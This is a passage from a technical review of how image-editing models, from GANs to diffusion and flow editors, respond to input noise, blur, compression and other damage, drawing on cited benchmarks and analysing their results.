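An early study tested whether such training also helps with unfamiliar damage. Chrysos, Kossaifi and Zafeiriou (2018), in *Robust Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained networks to restore small pictures of faces after removing 25% of the values in each colour channel. They then tested the networks on pictures with the same damage and a further 25% of the pixels turned black. For an ordinary network, the SSIM between the restored and original faces fell from 0.803 to 0.611. Their alternative network has a second branch that learns to reproduce undamaged faces, and both branches share one decoder, which keeps the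 output closer to a plausible face. Its SSIM fell from 0.834 to 0.721. Some loss was unavoidable because the black pixels removed information. The scores measure how well the networks repaired the pictures, so they can't show how stable an editor would be if asked to preserve the grain.

The most detailed evidence comes from Shi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Analysis of GAN-based Image-to-Image Translation Using Gaussian Noise Injection*. They trained several existing networks on sources with Gaussian noise of variance 0.04, a standard deviation of 51 levels. Their theory treats the problem as a mismatch between the pictures used in training and those used in testing. For a single Gaussian value with variance s, training noise of variance t and Gaussian test noise of variance e, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, is

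KL = ½ · (r − 1 − ln r), with r = (s + e) / (s + t)

The divergence is zero when the test noise e is as strong as the training noise t, and it grows as the test noise gets weaker or stronger. Shi and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian sources, training with noise reduces the divergence whenever e is greater than t/2. The same formula predicts that noise training increases the divergence on clean pictures, where e is 0, because they lack the noise the network was trained on.

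Their measurements show both effects. The table covers a network that turns portrait photographs into sketches. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features of a set of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower scores are better.

| Input | FID, trained on clean photographs | FID, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.5 | 64.1 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 26 levels | 53.3 | 34.5 |
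| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 51 levels | 108.3 | 31.2 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 102 levels | 404.0 | 64.9 |
| Spatially correlated noise | 176.5 | 36.7 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, density 15% | 162.2 | 37.4 |
| Defocus blur, third of six levels | 45.9 | 70.9 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 36.9 | 60.6 |
| JPEG, quality 6 | 71.4 | 53.7 |

Training with Gaussian noise protected the network against every other kind of random noise that Shi and colleagues tried, including coarser grain and salt-and-pepper noise. It did not reliably protect against blur or compression. At JPEG quality 20, the noise-trained network scored much worse than the ordinary one, and it scored better only when compression was extreme.

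The JPEG rows also show that a more stable network can produce worse sketches. Compression barely changes the noise-trained network's FID, which stays between 54 and 64, but its sketches from clean photographs are already worse than the ordinary network's. A noise test that measured only the change in score would favour the noise-trained network, even though a user with a lightly compressed photograph would be better off with the ordinary one.

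On clean photographs, the FID doubled and the LPIPS distance to the correct sketches rose by 18%, which is difficult to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' description of the loss as "marginal" and almost invisible. The change in FID on clean input varied between tasks. For a network that enlarges small pictures of faces, it rose from 34.8 to 43.9. For one that turns cats into dogs, it fell from 17.8 to 16.5 when a reference picture guided the result, but rose from 22.8 to 25.0 when a random code did.

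CycleGAN fared worst. Its FID for turning clean pictures of horses into zebras rose from 77 to 284. With noisy input the FID improved, but the zebras' heads and legs looked distorted. Bashkirova and colleagues had found no such harm, but they used noise of about 8 levels on the aerial photographs and added it between the two networks, whereas Shi and colleagues added noise of 51 levels to the source. A possible explanation is that the cycle loss required the second network to restore the horse with its noise, which would have given the first network even more information to hide in the zebra. Neither study tested this.

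Training with weaker noise can limit the loss of quality on clean pictures. According to the theory, if the variance of the noise in users' inputs is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the best training variance is half that maximum. The strongest noise in the sketch experiment had a variance of 0.16, so the predicted best was 0.08. The average FID with Gaussian noise was 42.2 for training at 0.04, 36.2 at 0.08 and 36.6 at 0.16. These results agree with the prediction, but the difference between the scores at 0.08 and 0.16 is too small to confirm it. Shi and colleagues nevertheless chose 0.04 as their default, partly to protect quality on clean pictures.

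Another option is to remove the noise first, without retraining the network. For Gaussian noise of 51 levels, denoising the photograph and giving it to the ordinary sketch network produced an FID of 36.5, compared with 31.2 for noise training. At 102 levels, denoising did better, with 45.4 against 64.9. Clean photographs that skip the denoiser keep their original score of 31.5. Denoising was much less successful with salt-and-pepper noise at a density of 30%, where a simple median filter left the FID at 241 and noise training reduced it to 74. Noise training is therefore most useful when the kind of noise is unknown, while denoising is better when most of the users' pictures are clean and the occasional noisy one has a familiar kind of grain.

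## How diffusion and flow editors damp or amplify input noise

CycleGAN uses a single network, but most diffusion editors have an encoder, a series of denoising steps and a decoder, each of which can shrink, preserve or enlarge the input noise. Flow editors, such as the one in *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025), also work on a latent in many small steps. The main difference is that their network predicts which way to move from random noise towards a picture, instead of predicting the noise to remove.

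Suppose the photograph of the parked car is 512 by 512 pixels, has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels, and is given to an editor built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. If the software shrinks the photograph first, averaging removes some of the noise. Otherwise, all the noise reaches the encoder.

### The encoder

The encoder in Stable Diffusion produces two arrays, a mean μ and a spread σ. Together they describe a range of possible latents:

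z = μ + σ ⊙ n

Here n is an array of fresh Gaussian random numbers, and ⊙ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. In *VOID*, a study of how to stop people from imitating protected pictures, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the sensitivity of both outputs in five encoders. Each sensitivity is a Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ holds for every pair of pictures x and x′.

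| Encoder | Mean output | Variance output |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.67 | 5.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.88 | 12.76 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.63 | 6.10 |
| SDXL | 0.86 | 3.95 |
| SDXL, retrained for a more regular latent | 0.87 | 3.91 |
| Average | 0.78 | 6.46 |

A constant below 1 means the total change shrinks, but the latent has 48 times fewer numbers than the picture, so each can change by more than a typical pixel does. On the encoder's scale from −1 to 1, 5 levels is 0.039. With a constant of 0.67, the RMS change in the latent is at most 0.67 × 0.039 × √48, or about 0.18. This encoder's latents have a standard deviation of about 5.5, so the noise is at most about 3% of their usual spread, compared with about 8% for the pixels in the photograph. On these figures, the encoder more than halves the noise relative to the usual spread, but doesn't remove it.

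Qiu and colleagues present the table without describing how they estimated the constants. The method matters because nobody can calculate the exact constant for a network this large. Comparing sample pictures may give too low a value, since an untested pair could be worse, while multiplying the constants of each layer usually gives a value that is far too high.

The constants for the mean are probably averages or samples, because true limits would conflict with another result in the paper. Protective perturbations of at most 8 levels reduced the average similarity between the latents of protected and original pictures to about 0.65. If this is cosine similarity, the latents moved by at least 76% of their length, whereas a true limit of 0.67 would allow only about 5%. The table may therefore describe random noise fairly well, but its constants don't limit the effect of a perturbation computed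 to distort the encoder's output.

The variance output matters only if the software draws a random latent. In the Diffusers library, the standard partial-noising pipeline does this by default, while the InstructPix2Pix pipeline uses the mean and ignores σ. For ordinary photographs σ is usually very small, so even a large relative change in it may have little effect. VOID, the paper's protective method, works partly by making σ much larger.

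A result known since the 1990s explains how noise in training can make a network smoother. Suppose training adds small noise ε with standard deviation τ to the input of a network f, whose correct output is y. Then

E‖f(x + ε) − y‖² ≈ ‖f(x) − y‖² + τ² · ‖J‖²

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the network's Jacobian. (This leaves out a term that disappears when the network fits its targets well.) Minimising the left side therefore also penalises strong reactions to small changes. However, an encoder like Stable Diffusion's adds its noise to the latent, so the penalty falls on the decoder. An encoder gets this protection directly only if its developers add noise to the training pictures themselves.

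### Why a 40-to-1 ratio is not a 40-fold reduction

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography*, compared how fast noise grows in a picture and in its latent. They added a·ε to a picture x to get x′, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and raised a from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001. At each strength they calculated the relative change in the picture, ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖, and in its latent. They divided each series by its value at a = 0.001 and fitted a straight line to the result. The slope was 1,006 for pixels and 24.7 for latents, which they describe as a damping ratio of about 40 to 1.

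By definition, the pixel slope has to be close to 1,000 for any picture, because noise that is 100 times stronger changes the pixels 100 times as much. The latent slope means that the same increase in noise raised the latent change to only about 3.4 times its starting value. Neither slope shows how large the latent change was at the start. If the relative change in the latent were 30 times that of the pixels at a = 0.001, the two would be about equal at a = 0.1, and the encoder would not have reduced the strongest noise.

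The slow growth is also surprising because a smooth encoder should respond to weak noise in proportion to its strength, which would give the latents a slope near 1,000 as well. The software may have drawn a new random latent each time, which would make the latents differ slightly even without added noise. This difference could outweigh the effect of the weakest noise, which is a quarter of a level on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounding inside the network could have a similar effect. Encoding the clean picture twice would show whether either explanation is right.

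### The editor's own noise

A partial-noising editor such as SDEdit makes its starting point, zₜ, by scaling the source down by √αₜ and adding noise ε much stronger than the input noise. If input noise changed the source latent by d, that change shrinks to √αₜ · d in zₜ.

Qiu and colleagues estimate that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a perturbation has shrunk to about 0.2 of its original size at step 700 of 1,000. The model's standard noise schedule gives about 0.29. At 0.29, the 3% disturbance in the car's latent shrinks to about 1% of the latent's usual spread, while the noise the editor adds has a standard deviation of 96% of that spread.

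This shrinking doesn't protect the edit by itself, since the source picture shrinks by the same factor. In a paired test, ε is also identical in both runs, so it cancels out when the tester subtracts one starting point from the other. The protection comes from what the denoising network has learned to do with such a noisy latent. Its training rewards it for estimating the average clean latent that could have produced zₜ. If a feature of the latent follows a Gaussian distribution with variance v, a change d in that feature moves the best estimate by g · d, where

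g = αₜ · v / (αₜ · v + 1 − αₜ)

| Feature of the latent | g at step 200 | g at step 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad feature, standard deviation 1 | 0.76 | 0.083 |
| Faint detail, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.0009 |

At either step, the estimate hardly responds to a change in faint detail. The model has to regenerate most of that detail, and the result depends largely on the seed, so grain in the source has little influence on grain in the output. However, the formula covers only one estimate for an idealised latent. Over a full edit, a small difference can still change the outcome, such as whether the model paints the wheels along with the car's body.

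Qiu and colleagues' tests of protective perturbations partly fit this account. They measured disruption with FID, where a higher score means the perturbation changed the set of edits more. The score for the ACE method fell from 168 at step 100 to 10 at step 900. The score for Smooth, another method, stayed between 124 and 158 up to step 700 and then dropped to 7. VOID scored about 300 at every step, so strong internal noise does not swamp every perturbation.

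### Running the model backwards

Noise in the source picture can also affect the edit through inversion, because the editor computes its starting noise from that picture. Xu and colleagues tested inversion for a purpose other than editing. They hid a message in the starting noise, generated a picture from it, added noise to the picture and ran the model backwards to recover the message. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, which works on latents, with a model that works directly on pixels. The table shows the percentage of message bits they recovered with one hiding method, where guessing would give 50%.

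| Noise setting | Pixel model | Latent model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| 0.001 | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| 0.01 | 85.9% | 95.5% |
| 0.1 | 56.7% | 79.7% |

The latent model starts slightly worse but withstands noise much better. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which they think filters out part of the noise. The two models also differ in their training images and design, so the encoder may not be the only cause. The gap is wider with Xu and colleagues' own hiding method (52.6% against 91.7% at the 0.01 setting), but that comparison is less fair because they made the hidden signal 20 times stronger in the latent model.

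Inversion, which runs generation backwards, can be fragile even when generation itself is stable. Generation tends to smooth out irregularities, so a range of starting noises leads to similar pictures. If generation halves a difference between two inputs, inversion must double it. A model trained on clean photographs rarely produces grain, so inversion may enlarge grain considerably. Running the model forwards again with the same description would shrink the difference back, but an edit changes the description, so the shrinking may no longer cancel the enlargement.

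### Conditioning and the limits of the Lipschitz bounds

Editors such as InstructPix2Pix give the network the encoded source image at every denoising step without adding noise to it, so their own noise does not hide the disturbance d.

Hu and colleagues derive a bound that helps to compare the two designs. They assume that each denoising step enlarges the distance between two latents by at most a factor Lₜ, and that step k adds an error of at most rₖ. If the starting latents differ by e, the final error is at most

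(L₁ · L₂ · … · L_T) · ‖e‖ + Σₖ (L₁ · … · Lₖ₋₁) · rₖ

The steps count down from T to 1, so an error made at step k passes through the remaining k − 1 steps. Hu and colleagues wrote this bound for inversion errors, but it also applies to input noise. In partial noising, e is √αₜ · d, T is the step at which the edit starts, and the second term disappears. In a conditioned editor with a fixed seed, the first term disappears because both edits start from the same random latent. Each rₖ is then at most Mₖ · ‖d‖, where Mₖ measures how sensitive step k is to the encoded source.

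The conditioned editor therefore lacks one form of protection against input noise, but its output does not necessarily change more. The network may have learned to ignore grain, in which case Mₖ is small, or it may have learned to copy grain into the output.

The bound can't show which of these happens in a real editor, because it is an upper limit and depends heavily on constants that Hu and colleagues did not measure. Over 50 steps, a factor of 1.02 per step allows an error to grow 2.7 times, and a factor of 1.1 allows it to grow 117 times. With a factor of 0.98, it would shrink to about a third. Hu and colleagues also assume that a suitable Lₜ exists only near the latents that occur during editing, so the bound doesn't cover a disturbance large enough to move the latent elsewhere.

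Their second bound concerns guidance, which makes an editor follow its instruction more closely. The model makes one prediction without the instruction, ε_u, and one with it, ε_c, and then exaggerates the difference by a factor s:

ε = ε_u + s · (ε_c − ε_u)

Hu and colleagues assume that neither the conditional prediction ε_c nor the unconditional prediction ε_u changes more than K times as fast as the latent x. They conclude that the guided prediction changes at most K(1 + s) times as fast, where s is the guidance scale. This does not follow when s is greater than 2. If ε_c = Kx and ε_u = −Kx, the guided prediction is (2s − 1)Kx. At s = 7.5, a common setting, its sensitivity is 14K, which exceeds their bound of 8.5K. Stronger guidance can still make an edit more sensitive to noise, as they conclude.

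A mask can limit how far noise spreads. If the software restores the source outside the mask after every step, the noise there reaches the decoder unchanged. Otherwise, the network can carry a disturbance from one part of the picture to another. Hu and colleagues show that, for a small change Δ inside the mask, the change outside it after one step is at most about ‖J_OI‖ · ‖Δ‖, where J_OI describes how strongly the outside responds to the inside. By the same reasoning, noise outside the mask could affect the edit inside it. For example, grain in the sky could affect how the editor paints a car.

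For repeated edits, Hu and colleagues replace the factors for single steps with one factor L for a whole edit. After m edits, an initial difference has grown by a factor of at most Lᵐ. They note that errors stay bounded if L is below 1. But an editor with L below 1 must lose some of the source, because one that keeps everything outside the requested change also keeps any difference between two backgrounds, so its L is at least 1.

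### The decoder

Stable Diffusion's decoder turns each group of four latent numbers into a block of 8 by 8 colour pixels. It has to produce visible texture from small differences in the latent, so it can also turn a small disturbance into a visible change. Seetha Ram and Elavazhagan attributed drift in null edits to the decoder, although their results did not separate its effect from that of the denoising network.

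Some evidence suggests that the decoder also smooths. Xu and colleagues compared the fine detail in sets of 20,000 generated pictures. Two methods of hiding messages in the starting noise left clear traces in the pixel model's pictures but much weaker ones in the latent model's. They attribute the difference to the decoder, but the denoising network could have removed the traces first. The experiment also changed the starting noise rather than a source picture.

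A tester with the model's weights can measure the encoder and decoder separately by encoding and decoding the clean and noisy versions of the photograph without the denoising steps. The pass-through share and residual ratio are then calculated as for an edit. If half the grain survives this round trip but only a tenth survives a full edit, the denoising steps removed most of the grain that the encoder and decoder left.

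### Noise that improves agreement with the prompt

In one experiment, noise in the source image appeared to improve the edit. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit pictures from Flickr8k, a set of more than 8,000 captioned photographs. A language model wrote two new prompts for each picture. One stayed close to the original caption, for example by changing a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin into a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house. The other described something unrelated, such as two cats on a couch.

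Tang and colleagues edited every photograph with and without PhotoGuard, a method that adds a protective perturbation, using five fixed seeds. They used two scores to measure how well each result matched the prompt: CLIP-S, which is based on CLIP similarity, and PAC-S++, a related score whose training included extra generated examples. They also tested style changes, with PhotoGuard on photographs and with two other methods, Mist and Glaze, on paintings. The table shows the share of pictures whose edits matched the prompt as well or better with protection.

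| Protection | Edit | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | Photograph, similar prompt | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| PhotoGuard | Photograph, unrelated prompt | 61.5% | 67.8% |
| PhotoGuard | Photograph, change of style | 77.5% | 68.4% |
| Mist | Painting, change of style | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Glaze | Painting, change of style | 54.1% | 56.9% |

Tang and colleagues then replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5, the same faint grain as in the car example. Average agreement with the prompt again rose for both kinds of prompt and on both scores. They show these increases only in a chart, without stating their size in the text. The table's percentages are for protective perturbations, so they don't show how often random noise helped.

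Tang and colleagues propose that the disturbance accumulates during generation and makes the latent noisier at each step. The prompt guides the removal of noise, so it can introduce more new content when the latent is noisier. They support this with intermediate pictures from one edit, which look noisier when the source carries PhotoGuard's perturbation.

The random grain seems too weak for this explanation. If the encoder reduces the grain to 3% of the latent's usual spread, the grain adds only about 0.005% to the total noise at step 700 and less than 0.1% at step 300. Either the grain would have to affect the model in some other way, or the encoder would have to be much more sensitive than Qiu and colleagues' table suggests.

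Some of the reported increase could also come from averaging. Tang and colleagues express each change as a percentage of the score for the clean picture's edit. If they averaged these percentages across pictures, the result could be positive even if noise had no effect. Suppose every edit, clean or noisy, is equally likely to score 20 or 30. The change is then zero half the time, +50% a quarter of the time and −33% a quarter of the time, which averages about +4%. Using the same seeds for clean and noisy pictures would reduce this bias but not necessarily remove it. The shares in the table don't have this problem, so the evidence is stronger for PhotoGuard than for random noise.

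Another possibility is that CLIP-S and PAC-S++ respond to grain or sharper texture in the output, even when its content is the same. Adding the grain to the finished clean edit and scoring it again would test this.

Even a real increase in how well the output matches the prompt may not be an improvement. A picture of two cats matches the prompt "two cats on a couch" better if nothing remains of the girl and the cabin in the source photograph. The main results don't measure how much of the source survived, so the increase could come from better edits or from edits that ignore more of the photograph.

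Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that this trade-off occurs with protective perturbations. They added either random noise or PhotoGuard's perturbation to five sets of pictures, then edited them by partial noising. In the table, CLIP-S measures agreement with the prompt. CLIP-I measures similarity between pictures, and they use it to judge whether the subject is still recognisable.

| Pictures | CLIP-S, random noise | CLIP-S, PhotoGuard | CLIP-I, random noise | CLIP-I, PhotoGuard |
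|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, first set | 32.87 | 33.17 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Objects, second set | 30.76 | 31.11 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Celebrity portraits | 18.38 | 20.06 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Other faces | 23.63 | 25.10 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Paintings | 34.34 | 33.75 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

In four of the five sets, edits of pictures with PhotoGuard noise matched the prompt better but preserved the subject less well than edits of pictures with random noise. The largest gains in prompt agreement were on faces, where similarity also fell the most. The comparison doesn't include clean pictures, so it can't show whether random noise has a milder version of the same effect.

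### Direct tests of current editors

Qiu and colleagues also used random noise as a control on two newer editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein. This is the closest thing available to a direct noise test of a recent editor. The table compares these two editors with three Stable Diffusion 1.5 editing methods, all on the first set of objects.

| Editor | FID | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, partial noising | 7.46 | 0.91 |
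| Stable Diffusion 1.5, filling in a masked area | 5.09 | 0.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, guided by outlines or poses | 5.60 | 0.93 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 7.64 | 0.93 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 11.13 | 0.91 |

If the scores compare edits of noisy pictures with edits of clean ones, random noise had a small effect on all the editors. It changed the edits from FLUX.1 Kontext about as much as those from partial noising with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and those from FLUX.2 Klein somewhat more. The random noise, which served as the control, could change each colour value by up to 8 levels, the same limit as for the protective methods. Its RMS would be 4.6 levels if the noise was uniform within that range, but could be as high as 8.

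These results are much weaker evidence than the paired test described earlier would provide. They cover one noise level and give no baseline variation, so a new seed alone might have produced the same scores. For FLUX.2 Klein, the ACE perturbation had an FID of 7.30, which was lower than the score for random noise. Either ACE has almost no effect on this editor, or differences of a few points mean little. FID also compares whole sets of pictures, so it can miss changes in individual edits.

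Other benchmarks of recent editors include noise for a different purpose. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), for instance, scores FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image on removing noise when instructed to. A limited search of research papers published since June 2025 found no paired noise test of a current open editor. The search did not separately cover tests of commercial services, so some may exist.

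## Whether noise robustness predicts behaviour on degraded photographs and in repeated edits

Faint random noise seems to change the edits of FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein only a little. Noise tests would be more useful for choosing an editor if they also predicted how it handles dim, blurred or recompressed photographs. If they do, the editors whose edits change least under noise should also change least under these other kinds of damage.

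A direct test would give about 20 editors the same photographs, instructions and seeds, and damage the photographs in turn with noise, blur, compression, low light and resizing. The tester would rank the editors under each kind of damage and compare the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. To be significant at the 5% level, the correlation would have to reach about 0.45 with 20 editors, or about 0.89 with six.

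The damage also has to be equally strong, and neither ImageNet-C's severity labels nor matching by PSNR ensures this. In Becker and colleagues' measurements, level 3 noise and level 2 contrast reduction have nearly the same PSNR (15.8 and 15.6 dB), but their LPIPS distances from the clean picture are 0.51 and 0.24. A transfer test should therefore use several strengths of each kind of damage and report both PSNR and LPIPS.

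It is unclear whether anyone has tested if an editor's robustness to noise predicts its behaviour on degraded photographs or in repeated edits. The closest studies instructed several editors to repair damaged photographs.

### Asking editors to remove the damage

In *Edit2Restore*, Yılmaz, Bilican and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose editors on standard sets of damaged pictures. They used a short instruction for each kind of damage, such as "Remove noise and grain, restore a clean and sharp image", and compared each output with the undamaged original. They also trained a small set of extra weights for FLUX.1 Kontext, using only 32 pairs of damaged and clean pictures per kind of damage. The table gives LPIPS distances, so lower is better. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 25 levels.

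| Editor | Noise | Haze | Rain | JPEG, quality 20 | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit 2509 | 0.119 | 0.202 | 0.120 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.141 | 0.219 | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit 2511 | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.134 | 0.212 | 0.322 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 0.229 | 0.268 | 0.117 | 0.243 | 0.257 |
| LongCat-Edit | 0.267 | 0.313 | 0.139 | 0.230 | 0.316 |
| Step1X-Edit | 0.446 | 0.547 | 0.180 | 0.311 | 0.351 |
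| FLUX.1 Kontext with extra training | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.031 | 0.161 | 0.140 |

Qwen-Image-Edit 2509 was the best of the six editors at removing noise and the worst at brightening dark photographs. With noise of standard deviation 15, it was practically equal to the specially trained version of FLUX.1 Kontext on LPIPS and better on FID.

Robustness to noise is an unreliable guide to how an editor handles other kinds of damage. From version 2509 to 2511, Qwen's editor became worse at removing noise but better at handling compression and low light. The small amount of extra training given to FLUX.1 Kontext also had uneven effects, reducing its LPIPS by 11% for noise, 50% for low light and 63% for haze.

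The haze column ranks the six editors in the same order as the noise column, but this may not mean that noise robustness predicts how well an editor handles haze. LPIPS measures the distance to the clean original, so an editor that recolours or shifts every picture scores badly whatever the damage. This may explain why Step1X-Edit comes last in almost every column.

The noise results are also limited by the size of the test photographs, which are only 481 by 321 pixels. The researchers enlarged them to 1,024 by 1,024 before editing, which spread each noisy pixel over several new ones, so the editors received coarser grain than they would in a noise test at full size. The low-light set contains only 15 photographs.

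Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RealRestorer*, avoided artificial damage altogether. Their benchmark consists of 464 photographs from the web with nine kinds of ordinary damage. No clean originals exist, so a vision-language model rates the damage before and after the edit from 0 (most severe) to 5 (none visible), and the restoration score (RS) is the improvement. They combine it with the LPIPS distance between the output and the damaged input:

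final score = 0.2 · (1 − LPIPS) · RS

The LPIPS term is meant to penalise editors that redraw the picture, but it also penalises them for removing the damage. The restoration score alone therefore better measures how well an editor handles each kind of damage, provided the model's ratings are accurate.

Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 scored 0.82 for noise but 0.08 for low light and 0.06 for haze. Nano Banana Pro scored slightly lower for noise, at 0.71, and far higher for haze, at 1.92. The next table shows how closely the ranking for noise matches the rankings for other damage in both studies. Each column covers six general editors. The second column leaves out FLUX.1 Kontext because its published results for noise and compression are identical, possibly due to a copying error.

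| Damage | Rank correlation with noise: standard test sets, by LPIPS | Rank correlation with noise: web photographs, by restoration score |
|---|---|---|
| Moiré patterns | – | 0.94 |
| Reflections | – | 0.94 |
| Rain | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Compression | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Haze | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Blur | – | 0.31 |
| Lens flare | – | 0.31 |
| Low light | −0.14 | 0.31 |

Moiré patterns are the wavy bands that appear when a camera photographs a screen or fine fabric. Like noise, reflections and rain, they lie on top of a picture that is still largely there. Blur and low light, which have much lower correlations, remove or weaken the picture itself. Editors that are good at removing one unwanted layer are plausibly good at removing others, but lens flare is also a layer and doesn't fit this pattern. Six editors are too few to confirm or rule out this explanation, and with this many comparisons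 one or two high correlations could easily arise by chance.

Step1X-Edit raises most of the correlations in the first column because it ranks low almost everywhere. Without it, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.50 for rain, from 0.37 to −0.10 for JPEG at quality 20 and from −0.14 to −0.50 for low light. Only the correlation for haze stays at 1. The two studies' disagreement about haze also suggests that the choice of editors and measure matters as much as the type of damage.

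Even rankings for noise alone can reverse from one test to another. Yang and colleagues also tested seven editors on 750 damaged photographs that have clean originals. By PSNR, Step1X-Edit came first for noise with 27.2 dB, although it had come last in both of the other comparisons. GPT-Image-1.5, which had removed the most noise from the web photographs, came last with 14.2 dB. It probably redraws pictures so that they look clean but don't match the originals pixel by pixel.

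### Repairing damage and working despite it

All these scores measure whether an editor can remove damage on request, while a noise test measures whether its other edits stay steady when the input is noisy. A pass-through share near 1 would be ideal when the request is to paint a car red, but a complete failure when the request is to remove the noise. An editor might do well at one and not the other, so a good restoration score doesn't show that its other edits are steady.

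Unified models can both answer questions about pictures and generate new ones, but a model may fail to use an ability it has. In *CLEAR*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 16 kinds of damage at three strengths to the pictures in six question-answering benchmarks. The score of Bagel, a unified model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 66.9 on clean pictures to 59.6 at the highest strength. Bagel never generated a cleaner version of the damaged picture to use in answering.

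Hao and colleagues then trained it to do so. When the new model judges a picture bad enough to need this step, it generates a cleaner latent and uses it to answer the question. It scored 70.3 on clean pictures and 65.0 on badly damaged ones, a drop of 5.3 points compared with 7.3 before. To check that the generated latent mattered, they replaced it with the latent of the damaged picture and left everything else the same. The score on damaged pictures fell from 65.0 to 62.1, so the model was using information from the generated latent.

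The benchmark requires answers rather than edits, and its overall scores combine all 16 kinds of damage, so they can't show whether performance on noisy images predicts performance on images with other kinds of damage. They do suggest that an editor with a good denoising score may not use that ability when the instruction is about something else.

### Why noise and other damage affect an editor differently

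A picture can be described as a sum of patterns, from broad changes of brightness to fine stripes. Photographs have most of their energy in the broad patterns. Independent noise spreads its energy evenly over all the patterns, so the noise is strongest, relative to the photograph, in fine detail.

Blur works differently because it adds nothing. A Gaussian blur with a radius of s pixels multiplies a pattern that repeats f times per pixel by

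exp(−2π²s²f²)

After a Gaussian blur with a radius of 1 pixel, stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep 98% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep 29%. The editor then has to leave the fine detail missing or invent it.

Besides losing fine detail, JPEG compression can leave visible edges between its blocks, because it rounds the patterns in each block separately. Haze mixes every pixel x with a pale light A:

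hazy pixel = t · x + (1 − t) · A

Here t is the share of the scene's light that gets through. The error is (1 − t)(A − x), which is large and has the same sign across whole areas of the picture, such as a dark forest. Low light also changes broad areas, and it weakens the signal relative to the camera's noise.

A single noise score can hide an editor's sensitivity to such broad changes. Suppose the broadest patterns make up a sixteenth of all the patterns in a picture. If an editor multiplies differences in these by g₁ and differences in the rest by g₂, its amplification ratio for independent noise is

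r₀ = √(g₁²/16 + 15g₂²/16)

A hypothetical editor with g₁ = 3 and g₂ = 0.5 has a ratio of 0.89, and one with 0.9 for both has a ratio of 0.90. They score almost the same on the noise test, but if haze or a change in lighting affects only the broadest patterns, the first editor's output will change more than three times as much as the second's. The same problem applies to any score that averages over all patterns equally. Testing with coarse noise as well as fine noise would reveal the difference.

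This calculation assumes that the editor responds in proportion to the disturbance, but real damage can also change what the editor recognises. If blur turns a number plate into a grey rectangle, the editor may treat it as part of the bumper and paint it red.

### What research on other vision models adds

Researchers have studied the same question for longer in image classifiers, with mixed results. After ImageNet-C made it easy to compare different kinds of damage, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin and colleagues, 2019) analysed them by frequency. It found that training with Gaussian noise made classifiers more robust to damage in fine detail, including noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and reduced contrast, which mainly affect broad patterns. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) was more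 encouraging. It found that carefully tuned noise training helped with many kinds of damage in ImageNet-C that the classifiers had not seen in training.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues compared 204 classifiers under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no benefit on new, naturally occurring sets of photographs. Most of those sets differed in content or source rather than in blur or compression, so the finding is more a warning about artificial tests in general than direct evidence about damaged photographs.

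In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models with some of the encoded picture hidden and some of it covered in Gaussian noise, and made the models recover the clean version internally. They then tested the models on pictures with severe noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as compression. The training raised scores for all four kinds of damage on all 11 benchmarks for the two models with detailed results.

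Part of this gain was a general improvement, since the training also raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on clean pictures by 4.4 points on GQA, a benchmark of questions about objects and their positions. The gain was 6.4 points with noise, 6.8 with blur, 7.6 with weather effects and 8.4 with digital damage, so the extra benefit over clean pictures was smallest for noise. The Gaussian noise used in training may not be the main cause of the gain, because in a separate comparison on clean pictures, training without it lowered the score by at most 5% on any benchmark.

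The results for the ordinary versions of two models also allow a small test of prediction. TextVQA is a benchmark of questions about text in photographs. The table shows how much of its clean score each model lost at the highest severity.

| Damage | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 24% | 58% |
| Blur | 46% | 59% |
| Digital damage | 19% | 28% |
| Weather effects | 17% | 13% |

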